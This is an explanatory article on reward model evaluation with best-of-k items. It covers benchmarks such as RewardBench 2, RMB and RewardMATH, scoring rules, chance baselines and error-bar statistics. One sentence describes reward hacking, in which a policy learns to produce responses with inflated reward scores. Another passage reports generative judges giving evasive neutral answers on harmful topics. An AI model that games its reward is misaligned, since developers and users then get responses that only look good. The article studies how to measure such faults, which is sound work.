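# Best-of-k items with several rejected answers in reward model evaluation

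## Reward models, pairwise test items and items with several wrong answers

A reward model, usually built from a language model, reads a prompt and a response and returns a score that is supposed to be higher for better responses. Developers use these scores to train language models and to pick among their outputs, so errors in the scores affect what users get. Researchers test a reward model by having it score answers to the same prompt that they already know are good or bad, then checking whether the good ones score higher. The first benchmarks compared one good answer with one bad one, while several newer ones use three, five or nine bad answers. The number of bad answers affects what a benchmark score means, how hard the test is and how well it distinguishes between reward models.

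### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models are trained on comparisons. A person, or a language model standing in for one, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Benchmarks use the same terms for responses labeled correct (or better) and incorrect (or worse). Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual recipe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Developers copy a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on a large set of such pairs. The training data show only which of the two responses should score higher, not what score either should get.

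The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

and training adjusts the model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. Only the gap between the two scores matters here. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, which is a good reason to test a reward model by comparing responses to the same prompt.

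*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) names two dominant reward model designs: models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, and generative reward models, which write out a judgment as text. An ordinary chatbot instructed to grade answers can serve as the generative kind. When a test item has several answers, a generative model can read them all side by side, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each one without seeing the others.

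### What the scores are for

One main use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model.

The other main use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does change the language model. The model in training, called the policy, writes responses, and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers directly instead of using a reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that general conversation has no such check, so training there still depends on a reward model's scores.

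Both uses select for responses that the reward model scores highly. In best-of-N sampling, one bad response with an inflated score is enough to spoil the result. In RLHF, the policy can learn to produce more and more such responses, a failure known as reward hacking.

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate that policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each one to train a separate version of the same 8-billion-parameter language model, put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, and gathered 12,190 votes over six days. They call this kind of test prohibitively expensive for routine use, so benchmarks with known answers serve as a cheaper substitute.

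### The pairwise item

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on preference data left over from earlier training projects. Annotators disagreed about those data so often that accuracy peaked at 60 to 70%. In March 2024 Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, which they present as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Each of its 2,985 items has one prompt, one chosen response and one rejected response. Where possible, the label has a checkable reason. For example, the chosen response may be working code and the rejected response the same code with a bug. The reward model scores the two responses separately and is correct if the chosen response gets the higher score, so random scoring would be correct 50% of the time.

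The best model in the original paper had an overall score of 89.0, and most of the top twenty were above 90 on the easier chat questions. Scores on the rest of the benchmark soon approached the maximum too. In July 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues wrote in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that scores on RewardBench "have begun to saturate". Five of the eight earlier open models in their main comparison scored between 93 and just over 95, and their own best model reached 97.8. They also found that when a model's score rose from about 80 to above 90, its results on seven newer benchmarks could improve, stay the same or get worse. By then, a higher RewardBench score was weak evidence that one reward model was better than another.

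### An item with several wrong answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a good example of the newer format. The prompt gives the three angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The chosen response works through the angles and correctly concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. Three rejected responses conclude that it is obtuse. Two assert that 80° is more than 90°, and the other reasons that since 80° is the largest angle, the triangle must be obtuse.

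The reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct response above all three wrong ones. In a made-up example, it gives the correct response 2.1 and the wrong ones 0.3, 1.4 and 2.6. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly but still fails the item. If the benchmark had kept only one wrong response, the reward model with the same scores would have passed against either of the first two and failed against the third, so its result would have depended on which one the benchmark's makers kept.

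A best-of-k test item has k responses, one chosen and k−1 rejected. The triangle question has k = 4, and a pairwise item has k = 2. Strict accuracy is the share of items on which the chosen response scores higher than every rejected one. A random scorer gets one item in k right on average, which is 25% for items like the triangle question and 50% for pairs. Some benchmarks also score such items in other ways.

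Generative reward models need a slightly different procedure. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on automated judges, describes one version, which shows the judge the prompt with all four responses in shuffled order and asks for the best. Malik and colleagues tried this and also asked for a separate rating of each response, then reported whichever setting worked better for the model.

The "Ties" subset of RewardBench 2 does not fit the format. Its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each have several equally right answers, and it has its own scoring rule. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (November 2026) still uses the other five subsets in their original form, testing its reward models with one correct response against three incorrect ones.

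### How the format spread

Three benchmarks with more than two responses per prompt appeared in October 2024. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. Each item has one correct solution to a mathematics problem and nine incorrect ones, and the reward model has to score the correct solution above all nine.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers everyday and unsafe requests instead of mathematics. Besides pairs, it has 3,786 lists with one winner and two to five losers, so k runs from 3 to 6. These prompts often have no single correct answer, so a winner only has to be better than the losers. GPT-4 rated every response on a five-point scale, and a response could be a winner if at least two others had lower ratings.

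Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark from Frick and colleagues, has the largest sets, with 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts. The designers removed prompts where the responses were all right or all wrong, and mostly kept those where between 10% and 90% were right. Because the number of correct responses varies, these sets are similar to best-of-k items but are not examples of them. The benchmark also includes ordinary pairs.

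RewardBench 2 followed in June 2025 with 1,865 prompts. Ai2 (2025), the research institute behind both versions, called it "substantially harder" than the first. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) published the paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, which lists it as *RewardEval*.

| Benchmark | Authors | First release | Correct or best responses | Wrong or worse responses | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
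| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | March 2024 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RewardMATH | Kim and colleagues | October 2024 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| RMB, best-of-N set | Zhou and colleagues | October 2024 | 1 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, sampled sets | Frick and colleagues | October 2024 | varies | varies | no fixed k (32 responses) |
| RewardBench 2, except Ties | Malik and colleagues | June 2025 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

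### Why designers added wrong answers

A benchmark can show little further improvement once the best models score in the high nineties, and Malik and colleagues wanted a test on which developers could keep improving. They report that leading models on the old benchmark score 20 or more points lower on the new one. The gap is larger in mathematics. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, reports accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics problems but about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH.

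The extra wrong answers are not the only possible cause of that, because RewardBench 2 also has new prompts and subjects, and RewardMATH changed who wrote the solutions. Results within RewardBench 2 show that setting k = 4 does not guarantee a hard test. On three subsets that each use one chosen response and three rejected ones, the best model from Liu and colleagues scores 67.8 for following precise instructions, 97.3 for safety and 99.2 for Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. If none of the wrong answers is tempting, three are about as easy to beat as one. The benchmark as a whole is not saturated, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which is part of a database of test results and has 188 models on record.

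The designers also worried about low scores, which are hard to interpret on a pairwise test because a model that has learned nothing already gets 50%. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, three of the twenty best models scored 47.1, 49.1 and 50.7, all close to chance. Malik and colleagues argue that a 25% baseline makes low scores more robust, especially on difficult subsets. One well-known 27-billion-parameter reward model gets only 37.5% on precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, which is poor but visibly above guessing. How much the lower baseline helps in practice also depends on the error bars, which depend on the number of items.

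Kim and colleagues objected instead that RewardBench judged a model on each mathematics problem by a single comparison. Their project page warns against "hasty generalization", meaning a conclusion drawn from too few cases. For example, the correct solutions in RewardBench's mathematics items were written by people, who tend to skip steps, while the wrong ones were written by GPT-4, which spells out every step. A reward model that favors short solutions could therefore do very well on those items without being able to follow the mathematics. Using nine wrong solutions from a range of models makes it harder for a reward model to pass because of one incidental difference like this.

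This seems to me the most interesting of the arguments, though it has a limit that the triangle question makes plain.

The three wrong responses all make the same mistake about the same angle. A reward model that catches the mistake in one response will probably catch it in the other two, so the two extra comparisons add less information than they would if each wrong response made a different mistake.

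### Best-of-k items and best-of-N sampling

Zhou and colleagues also argue that pairwise accuracy does not directly test a reward model's job, which is to reward high-quality responses. They therefore modelled their multi-answer test on best-of-N sampling and called it "Best-of-N evaluation". Malik and colleagues call theirs a "best-of-4" format. Frick and colleagues use a confusingly similar name, "best of K", for curves that do simulate sampling and show how often the reward model's top pick is correct as the number of responses grows from 1 to 32.

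Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to choose a response for the user from N unlabelled responses, which normally come from one language model. A best-of-k item tests the reward model. Its creators select the responses so that exactly one is correct, and they know which one it is. The responses often come from many sources; RewardBench 2 uses 20 different models and some human writing.

Best-of-k items and best-of-n sampling can also differ in difficulty. If a language model answers the triangle question 16 times and gets it right 12 times, the reward model only has to rank one of those 12 answers first. It could rank all four wrong answers above the other 11 correct ones and the user would still see a correct answer. A best-of-k item has only one correct response, so the reward model must rank that one first. On the other hand, if all 16 sampled answers are wrong, no reward model can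 select a correct one, whereas a best-of-k item always includes a correct response. A strict accuracy of 80% at k = 4 therefore does not mean that best-of-4 sampling will return a correct answer 80% of the time.

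## What probability theory predicts for chance scores, difficulty and error bars

The chance baseline of 1/k follows from symmetry. If a reward model draws the k scores for an item independently from a single distribution, with no ties, each response is equally likely to score highest. Only one of them is the chosen response, so the model gets the item right with probability 1/k, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the ten-response items in RewardMATH, the baseline is 10%.

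Ties need their own rule because a chatbot judge that rates each response from 1 to 10 often gives several the same rating. Malik and colleagues split the point, so the judge gets half a point if the chosen response shares the top rating with one other response, and a quarter in a four-way tie. A judge that gives every response a 7 therefore scores exactly 25%, whereas it would score 100% if ties counted as wins.

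A reward model that consistently prefers bad responses scores below chance. Malik and colleagues trained such models on purpose by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the training data, and one of them averages 6.1 on RewardBench 2.

### Why wins on the same item go together

Cubing a reward model's pairwise accuracy is not a valid way to calculate its strict accuracy with three rejected responses. For a model with a pairwise accuracy of 76%, meaning that it scores the chosen response above a typical rejected response 76% of the time, cubing gives 0.76³, or 44%. But for a random scorer, cubing gives 0.5³, or 12.5%, when its strict accuracy is 25%.

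Multiplying the win probabilities works only if the comparisons are independent, and these three share a chosen response. A chosen response that gets a very high score from the reward model will probably beat all three rejected ones, while one that gets a low score will probably lose to more than one. Wins and losses therefore cluster by item, and the chosen response beats all three more often than independence predicts.

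F(x) is the probability that a rejected response scores below x. A chosen response with score x beats a given rejected response with probability F(x), and it beats all k−1 of them with probability F(x)^(k−1) if their scores are independent of each other. Pairwise accuracy is the average of F(x) over the chosen responses, and strict accuracy is the average of F(x)^(k−1).

Suppose half of the chosen responses always beat a rejected response and the other half do so 52% of the time. Pairwise accuracy is then 76%, and strict accuracy at k = 4 is the average of 1 and 0.52³, which is 57%. An average of cubes is never smaller than the cube of the average, so the lowest strict accuracy possible with 76% pairwise accuracy under these conditions is 0.76³, or 44%.

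### The equal-variance normal model

Getting a single number out of this requires an assumption about how the scores spread out. Psychologists settled on one long ago for experiments in which a person has to pick the one stimulus, out of several, that contains a faint signal. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, start from a general formula in which every wrong option can have its own distribution. They then make the usual simplification, which is that all the scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that the right option's mean is higher by d standard deviations. In the terms used here, strict accuracy is

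P = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal score falls below x. The formula goes through every score x that the chosen response might get, weights it by how likely it is, and multiplies by the chance that all k−1 rejected responses score lower. For a reward model, d is the gap between the mean scores of good and bad responses. At d = 0 the integral equals 1/k for every k, as it should. For pairs it reduces to Φ(d/√2).

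At d = 1, the formula gives 0.76 for k = 2, 0.55 for k = 4 and 0.34 for k = 10. Treating the comparisons as independent and multiplying their probabilities would give 0.44 for k = 4 and 0.08 for k = 10, so the error grows with the number of options. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979) used the same calculation in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* to replace an older table that contained mistakes. Their table lists d = 0.99 for a score of 55% on four options.

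Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, simplify the calculation. The chosen response only has to beat the best of the rejected ones, and the best of several normal scores is itself roughly normal. For k = 4 this gives P ≈ Φ((d − 0.839)/1.255), which is accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. The 0.839 is approximately how far the best of three rejected responses scores above the average one. A chosen response with d = 1 is therefore a full standard deviation better than the average rejected response, but only about 0.16 better than the best of three. The best rejected response's lead over the average one grows more and more slowly as k increases, reaching 1.73 at k = 16 and 2.50 at k = 100.

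### What happens when the assumptions fail

Real scores may not follow this pattern. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,400 answers to a single mathematics question and plotted a reward model's scores for the correct and incorrect ones. The two distributions overlapped, as the normal model predicts for an imperfect reward model, but distributions can overlap without being normal or equally wide.

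Strict accuracy depends heavily on how widely the chosen scores vary relative to the rejected ones. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, describe equal variance as a limiting assumption that researchers make for convenience, and they offer software that doesn't require it. With pairwise accuracy held at 76%, if the chosen responses all get the same score and the rejected ones vary, the wins are independent and strict accuracy at k = 4 is 44%. If instead the rejected responses all get the same score and the chosen ones vary, a chosen response beats either all of them or none, so strict accuracy is 76%. The 55% from the equal-variance model lies between these two extremes.

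In the normal model, the rejected responses are also unrelated to one another, but the three in the triangle question were related. If the scores of rejected responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, a reward model with d = 1 gets 62% at k = 4 instead of 55%. With a correlation of 1, all three rejected responses get the same score, so the reward model gets 76%, as it would with only one rejected response.

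Large differences in quality among the rejected responses lower strict accuracy instead. Suppose 100 items each have one tempting wrong answer and two obviously bad ones. A reward model with an average pairwise accuracy of 76% gets 72 of the 300 comparisons wrong. If all 72 errors involve the tempting answers, they fall on different items, and strict accuracy is 28%. This is below the 44% predicted by independence, which is the minimum only when the wrong answers are interchangeable.

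So at k = 4, a pairwise accuracy of 76% is compatible with a strict accuracy anywhere from 28% to 76%. The normal model shows how the number of responses affects strict accuracy when everything else stays the same, but it doesn't provide a very reliable way to convert a published pairwise score into a strict one.

### Do more wrong answers tighten the error bars?

A benchmark's items are a sample of the items its designers might have written, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. When each item is simply right or wrong, the formula is

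SE = √(P(1 − P)/n)

where P is the score and n is the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

The mathematics subset of RewardBench 2 has 183 items. On a test of that size, a random scorer's standard error is 3.7 percentage points with pairs, 3.2 with four responses and 2.2 with ten. The error shrinks because it depends on P(1 − P), which is largest when the score P is 50%, and a random scorer's score moves away from 50% as k grows. A decent model's score moves towards 50%, so a lower baseline can make it less precise. At d = 1, going from two responses to four lowers the score from 76% to 55% and raises the standard error from 3.2 to 3.7 points.

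The gap between a decent model and chance, measured in standard errors, is larger for items with more responses. With pairs, the d = 1 model scores 26 points above the baseline, which is 7.0 times the standard error of a random scorer. With four responses, it scores 30 points above, or 9.4 standard errors. At k = 10, the gap shrinks to 24 points but equals 10.9 standard errors because random scores vary less. More wrong answers therefore make it easier to tell whether a reward model has learned anything at all.

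### Information per item

Most users of a benchmark want to know which of two decent models is better. For that, the width of the error bar matters less than how the width compares with the change in score that a real difference in quality produces. A standard way to combine the two is

information per item = (dP/dd)² / (P(1 − P))

The numerator is the square of the slope, which is how fast the score rises as d rises, and the denominator is the variance of a single item's score. With n items, the standard error of an estimate of d is 1/√(n × information), so doubling the information per item halves the number of items needed for the same standard error.

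At d = 1, a pair carries 0.265 units of information about d and a four-response item carries 0.405, about 1.5 times as much. The expected scores of a model with d = 1 and a better one with d = 1.3 are 6 points apart on pairs and 9 points apart on four-response items. With 183 items and no further refinements, the standard error of the difference also grows, from 4.2 points to 5.1, but the difference still rises from 1.4 standard errors to 1.8.

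The advantage depends heavily on how good the reward model is. The table adds a weak model, with d = 0.5, and a strong one, with d = 2.5. The last column divides the information by k to give the information per labelled response.

| Reward model | k | Strict accuracy | Standard error with 183 items | Information per item | Information per labelled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (d = 0.5) | 2 | 63.8% | 3.6 | 0.304 | 0.152 |
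| Weak (d = 0.5) | 4 | 39.3% | 3.6 | 0.402 | 0.101 |
| Weak (d = 0.5) | 10 | 19.9% | 3.0 | 0.372 | 0.037 |
| Middling (d = 1) | 2 | 76.0% | 3.2 | 0.265 | 0.132 |
| Middling (d = 1) | 4 | 55.2% | 3.7 | 0.405 | 0.101 |
| Middling (d = 1) | 10 | 34.1% | 3.5 | 0.449 | 0.045 |
| Strong (d = 2.5) | 2 | 96.1% | 1.4 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Strong (d = 2.5) | 4 | 90.7% | 2.2 | 0.202 | 0.051 |
| Strong (d = 2.5) | 10 | 80.9% | 2.9 | 0.343 | 0.034 |

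For the strong model, a four-response item gives as much information as 2.1 pairs and a ten-response item as much as 3.6, even though the error bars on the raw scores widen as responses are added. This happens on a saturated benchmark, where nearly every pair is too easy. For the weak model, a four-response item gives only as much information as 1.3 pairs, and a ten-response item gives less than a four-response one. The weak model fails about 80% of the ten-response items, and a small improvement rarely lets it score the best response above every rejected one on an item it had failed.

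Research on perception reaches broadly similar conclusions. *Mapping the Contrast Sensitivity of the Visual Field With Bayesian Adaptive qVFM* says that adding alternatives lowers the guessing rate and makes the accuracy curve steeper. The same holds under the normal model, except for weak reward models on long items. At d = 0.5, the slope is lower with ten responses than with two. *d' and variance of d' for four-alternative forced choice (4-AFC)* (2010), a paper on taste tests and similar experiments, calls the four-option format only "slightly more powerful" than those with two or three.

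Vancleef, Read and colleagues (2018) give a more generous estimate in *Two choices good, four choices better*, a study of depth perception in children. In their simulations, a four-option test was as precise as a two-option test with twice as many trials. In their experiment, 30 four-option trials did about as well as 60 two-option trials. However, the simulations used a different curve from the normal model and set the threshold at 75% correct in both formats. Under the normal model, someone who gets 75% with two options would get only about 54% with four. The factor of two is therefore not a prediction for reward models, though it happens to be close to the normal model's figure for strong ones.

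### The same number of labelled responses

A four-response item needs twice as many labelled responses as a pair, so comparing equal numbers of items favours the longer format. Suppose a benchmark's designers can collect 732 labelled responses. They could make 366 pairs, 183 four-response items or 73 ten-response items. For a model with d = 1, the standard error of d is 0.10 with the pairs, 0.12 with the four-response items and 0.17 with the ten-response items, so pairs from separate prompts give the most precise estimate. For the strong model, four-response items are very slightly more precise than pairs, and ten-response items are still the least precise.

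The right comparison depends on what is scarce. Each pair in this calculation has its own prompt, so the 366 pairs need twice as many prompts as the 183 longer items. Good prompts can be hard to find. Malik and colleagues kept 1,865 of about 3,000 prompts they considered high-quality after further checks. The one-for-one comparison, which favors more responses in most cases, suits a designer with a fixed set of prompts and a supply of known wrong answers. Computing time is unlikely to affect the choice, since an average 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes to run on all of RewardBench 2.

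I think using four responses is a sensible compromise rather than an optimum. It beats using a pair at all three quality levels in the table and avoids the loss that ten responses bring for weak models.

### A score of 37.2% on 160 items

For example, in the Precise Instruction Following subset of RewardBench 2, reward models must pick the one response that obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 37.2% on the subset's 160 items, although it's among the ten best models overall in Malik and colleagues' table.

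The score of 37.2% has a standard error of 3.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 45%. The score is 3.6 standard errors above the 25% expected by chance, using the standard error of a random scorer. The model has clearly learned something about following instructions, but how much is less certain. In the normal model, the score corresponds to a d of about 0.43. Converting the ends of the interval to d, as Bradley and Massof do, gives a range from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, which would correspond to 55% to 68% on a pairwise test.

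A model with d = 0.43 should score about 62% on pairs, which with 160 items is 3.0 standard errors above chance. Using four responses lowers the chance baseline and gives a larger margin, but the benefit here is modest, because a pairwise test of the same size would probably also have shown that the model beats chance.

A common way to put tests with different baselines on one scale is the chance-corrected score,

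(P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is 0 for a random scorer and 1 for a perfect one. For 37.2% it comes to 16%. One way to read this is that the model knows the answer to 16% of the items and guesses on the rest. The correction stretches the error bar by the same factor as the score, to 5.1 points, so it adds no precision.

Correcting for chance also fails to make scores comparable across different values of k. A model with d = 1 has a corrected score of 52% on pairs, 40% on four-response items and 27% on ten-response items, even though its ability is the same. Reward models usually give somewhat informative scores, rather than either identifying the correct response or picking at random, so adding rejected responses makes it more likely that one of them outscores the correct response.

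Converting to d avoids this problem if the normal model is roughly right. *Measuring visual information gathering in individuals with ultra low vision* uses d for a set of visual tasks with two, three and four options, because chance performance is then d = 0 whatever the number of options. The researchers rejected Rasch analysis, a standard method for scoring questionnaires, which split their tasks into separate bands according to the number of options.

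### Comparing two models on the same items

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the next model down in the overall ranking, scores 41.9% on the same 160 items, 4.7 points more than QRM-Gemma. If the two scores came from separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 5.5 points, and a gap of 4.7 points could easily arise by chance.

But both models answered the same items, and some items are hard for almost everyone. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item and computing the standard error of those differences. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, drop out of the comparison. In terms of the correlation r between the two sets of results, the formula is

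SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With r = 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, the standard error falls from 5.5 points to 3.9. The two models would then disagree on about 39 of the 160 items. A gap of 4.7 points is still only 1.2 standard errors, so we can't tell from the subset which of them follows instructions better. Detecting a gap of that size 80% of the time would take about 850 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 61.9% on the subset, high enough to show that it's ahead of both without this refinement.

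A judge that writes out its reasoning can give a different verdict each time, which adds a second source of noise. Miller suggests averaging several runs of such a judge on each item. In one example with right-or-wrong scoring and difficulty spread evenly from easy to hard, a second run cuts the variance by a third. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. An ordinary reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so rerunning it does not reduce the variance.

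RewardBench 2 takes an unweighted average across subsets, so small subsets also weigh heavily in the overall score. Each instruction-following item counts about three times as much as one of the 495 Focus items. QRM-Gemma's average over the five subsets with four-response items has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The instruction-following and mathematics subsets contain 19% of the items but contribute 83% of the variance. The overall scores of QRM-Gemma and INF-ORM, 76.7 and 76.5, are too close to show which model is better.

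Readers of a leaderboard can make many such comparisons at once. The 21 models in Malik and colleagues' main table form 210 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about ten of the differences would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for the number of comparisons, counting even those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

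### Several pairs from one prompt

A four-response item can also be split into three pairs, each with the same chosen response and a different rejected one. The 183 mathematics items would then give 549 pairs. Wins by the same chosen response are positively correlated, which is also why multiplying pairwise accuracies gave the wrong answer earlier. In the normal model at d = 1, the correlation between two such wins is 0.31. The true standard error is therefore higher than the 1.8 points the formula gives when all 549 pairs are treated as independent.

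The remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats the prompt as the sampled unit and allows for any correlation within it. When every prompt yields m pairs and the correlation is ρ, the correction multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For three pairs per prompt the factor is 1.27, which raises a standard error of 1.8 points to 2.3. For the nine pairs in a RewardMATH item it's 1.86. The correction is larger when rejected responses share a mistake, because ρ is higher.

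Miller found factors of this size in ordinary language model tests. On MGSM, where each question appears in several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. To avoid this, it resamples whole questions, keeping all the variants of a question together, and the same method works for pairs that share a prompt.

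The formula also limits how much extra wrong answers can improve the precision of a pairwise accuracy estimate. With a correlation of 0.31, the three pairs from a four-response item are equivalent to 1.9 independent pairs, and the nine pairs from a ten-response item are equivalent to 2.6. The limit is 3.3, however many wrong answers to the same prompt are added.

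## Scoring rules in published benchmarks

In the made-up scores for the triangle question, the reward model gave the correct response 2.1 and the wrong ones 0.3, 1.4 and 2.6. The model gets no points for this item under strict accuracy, because one wrong response scored higher than the correct one. It gets two thirds of a point under average pairwise accuracy, because it ranked two of the three pairs correctly. It gets half a point under reciprocal rank, a measure from research on search engines, because the correct response came second.

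All three rules depend only on b, the number of rejected responses that outscore the chosen one. Here b = 1 and k = 4. The benchmark score is the average credit over all items.

| Rule | Credit for one item | Credit in the example | Chance at k = 4 | Chance at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 1 if b = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Average pairwise accuracy | (k − 1 − b)/(k − 1) | 2/3 | 50% | 50% |
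| Reciprocal rank | 1/(1 + b) | 1/2 | 52% | 29% |

A random scorer is equally likely to put the chosen response in any of the k places, so the chance values are 1/k for strict accuracy, 1/2 for average pairwise accuracy for any k, and (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k for reciprocal rank.

Mean reciprocal rank equals strict accuracy averaged over all item lengths from 1 to k, where each shortened item keeps the correct response and a random selection of the wrong ones. On the triangle question, the model would always pass with no wrong responses, two times in three with one, one time in three with two, and never with all three. The average of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 is 1/2, which is the reciprocal rank. The average includes items with only one response, which no model can fail, and this is part of the reason the chance value of mean reciprocal rank is so high.

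RewardBench 2 uses strict accuracy on five of its six subsets, and RMB uses it on its lists of one winner and several losers. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also reports strict accuracy for RewardMATH, but calls the rule "fairly strict" and adds mean reciprocal rank. A reward model that ranked the correct solution second on every problem would have a strict accuracy of 0% and a mean reciprocal rank of 50%.

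### The same models on pairs and on lists

RMB is useful for comparing strict accuracy with pairwise accuracy because Zhou and colleagues ran 19 models on both its pairs and its lists. Here are the scores for six of those models, in percent.

| Model | Type | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | generative | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
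| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | generative | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | ordinary | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | ordinary | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | generative | 76.3 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | generative | 61.3 | 28.9 | 60.2 | 24.9 |

Scores average 17.5 points lower on the lists than on the pairs. The normal model predicts roughly this drop, from 76% on pairs to 63% with two rejected responses and 55% with three. The match can only be rough because the pairs and the lists contain different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues left out pairs whose quality ratings were 2.5 or more points apart, but describe no such limit for the lists. The lists also vary in length, so chance accuracy is between 17% and 33%, and Llama 2's 24.9% on harmlessness may be no better than guessing.

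Generative models lost more points than ordinary reward models did, 22 against 16 on harmlessness. The procedure probably explains some of this difference. An ordinary reward model scores the winner once and uses that score in every comparison. A generative judge in RMB compares the winner with one loser at a time, in separate prompts, and has to pick the winner every time, so each prompt is another chance to make a mistake. Zhou and colleagues also found that generative models sometimes give neutral answers on harmful topics because of their own safety policies, and one such answer fails the whole list.

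Pairs and lists rank the models in nearly the same order for helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation for harmlessness is only 0.65. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is seven points ahead of Eurus-RM-7b on the harmlessness pairs but more than two points behind it on the harmlessness lists. Two Skywork critic models each have the same harmlessness score on pairs and lists, 61.4% for one model and 57.8% for the other. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that generative critics are promising, but scores that match to three digits on two different test sets may be a copying error.

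RMB's pairs separate the models at least as well as its lists do, mostly because there are so many more of them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the lists differentiate better, since the standard deviation of the 19 helpfulness scores is 12.1 points on lists and 7.6 on pairs. But a wider spread helps only if the standard errors don't grow in proportion. The helpfulness set has 2,109 lists and 10,067 pairs. A typical standard error on the lists is about 1.1 points, so the spread between models is about 11 standard errors. On the pairs, the spread is about 18 standard errors if all the pairs are independent, and about 12 if pairs from the same prompt are as correlated as the normal model suggests.

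### A grid of styles

An item's rejected responses can all contain the same mistake. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) starts with one correct and one incorrect answer to each prompt and uses GPT-4o to produce each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. It then compares every correct version with every incorrect one, which gives a 3-by-3 grid of pairs.

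The grid yields three averages. "Normal" accuracy covers the three pairs in which both responses have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response has it. Chance is 50% for all three averages, since each cell is an ordinary pairwise comparison.

RM-Bench includes an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment on quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Both wrong responses make the same mistake, so the extra length must account for the higher score. On these three responses, strict accuracy would be 0 and average pairwise accuracy 1/2, but neither would show the effect of length. The grid shows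 it by keeping comparisons separate by style.

The best overall accuracy in the original paper was about 70%. On the hard comparisons, leading models averaged 46.6%, slightly below chance. Requiring a model to get all nine pairs right would have mixed this weakness with ordinary failures to detect the error.

### Curves instead of items

Preference Proxy Evaluations has 32 responses per prompt and no fixed number of correct ones, so none of the rules above fits it directly. Frick and colleagues draw K of the 32 responses at random and check whether the one the reward model scores highest is correct. They repeat this for every K from 1 to 32 and plot the share of correct selections against K.

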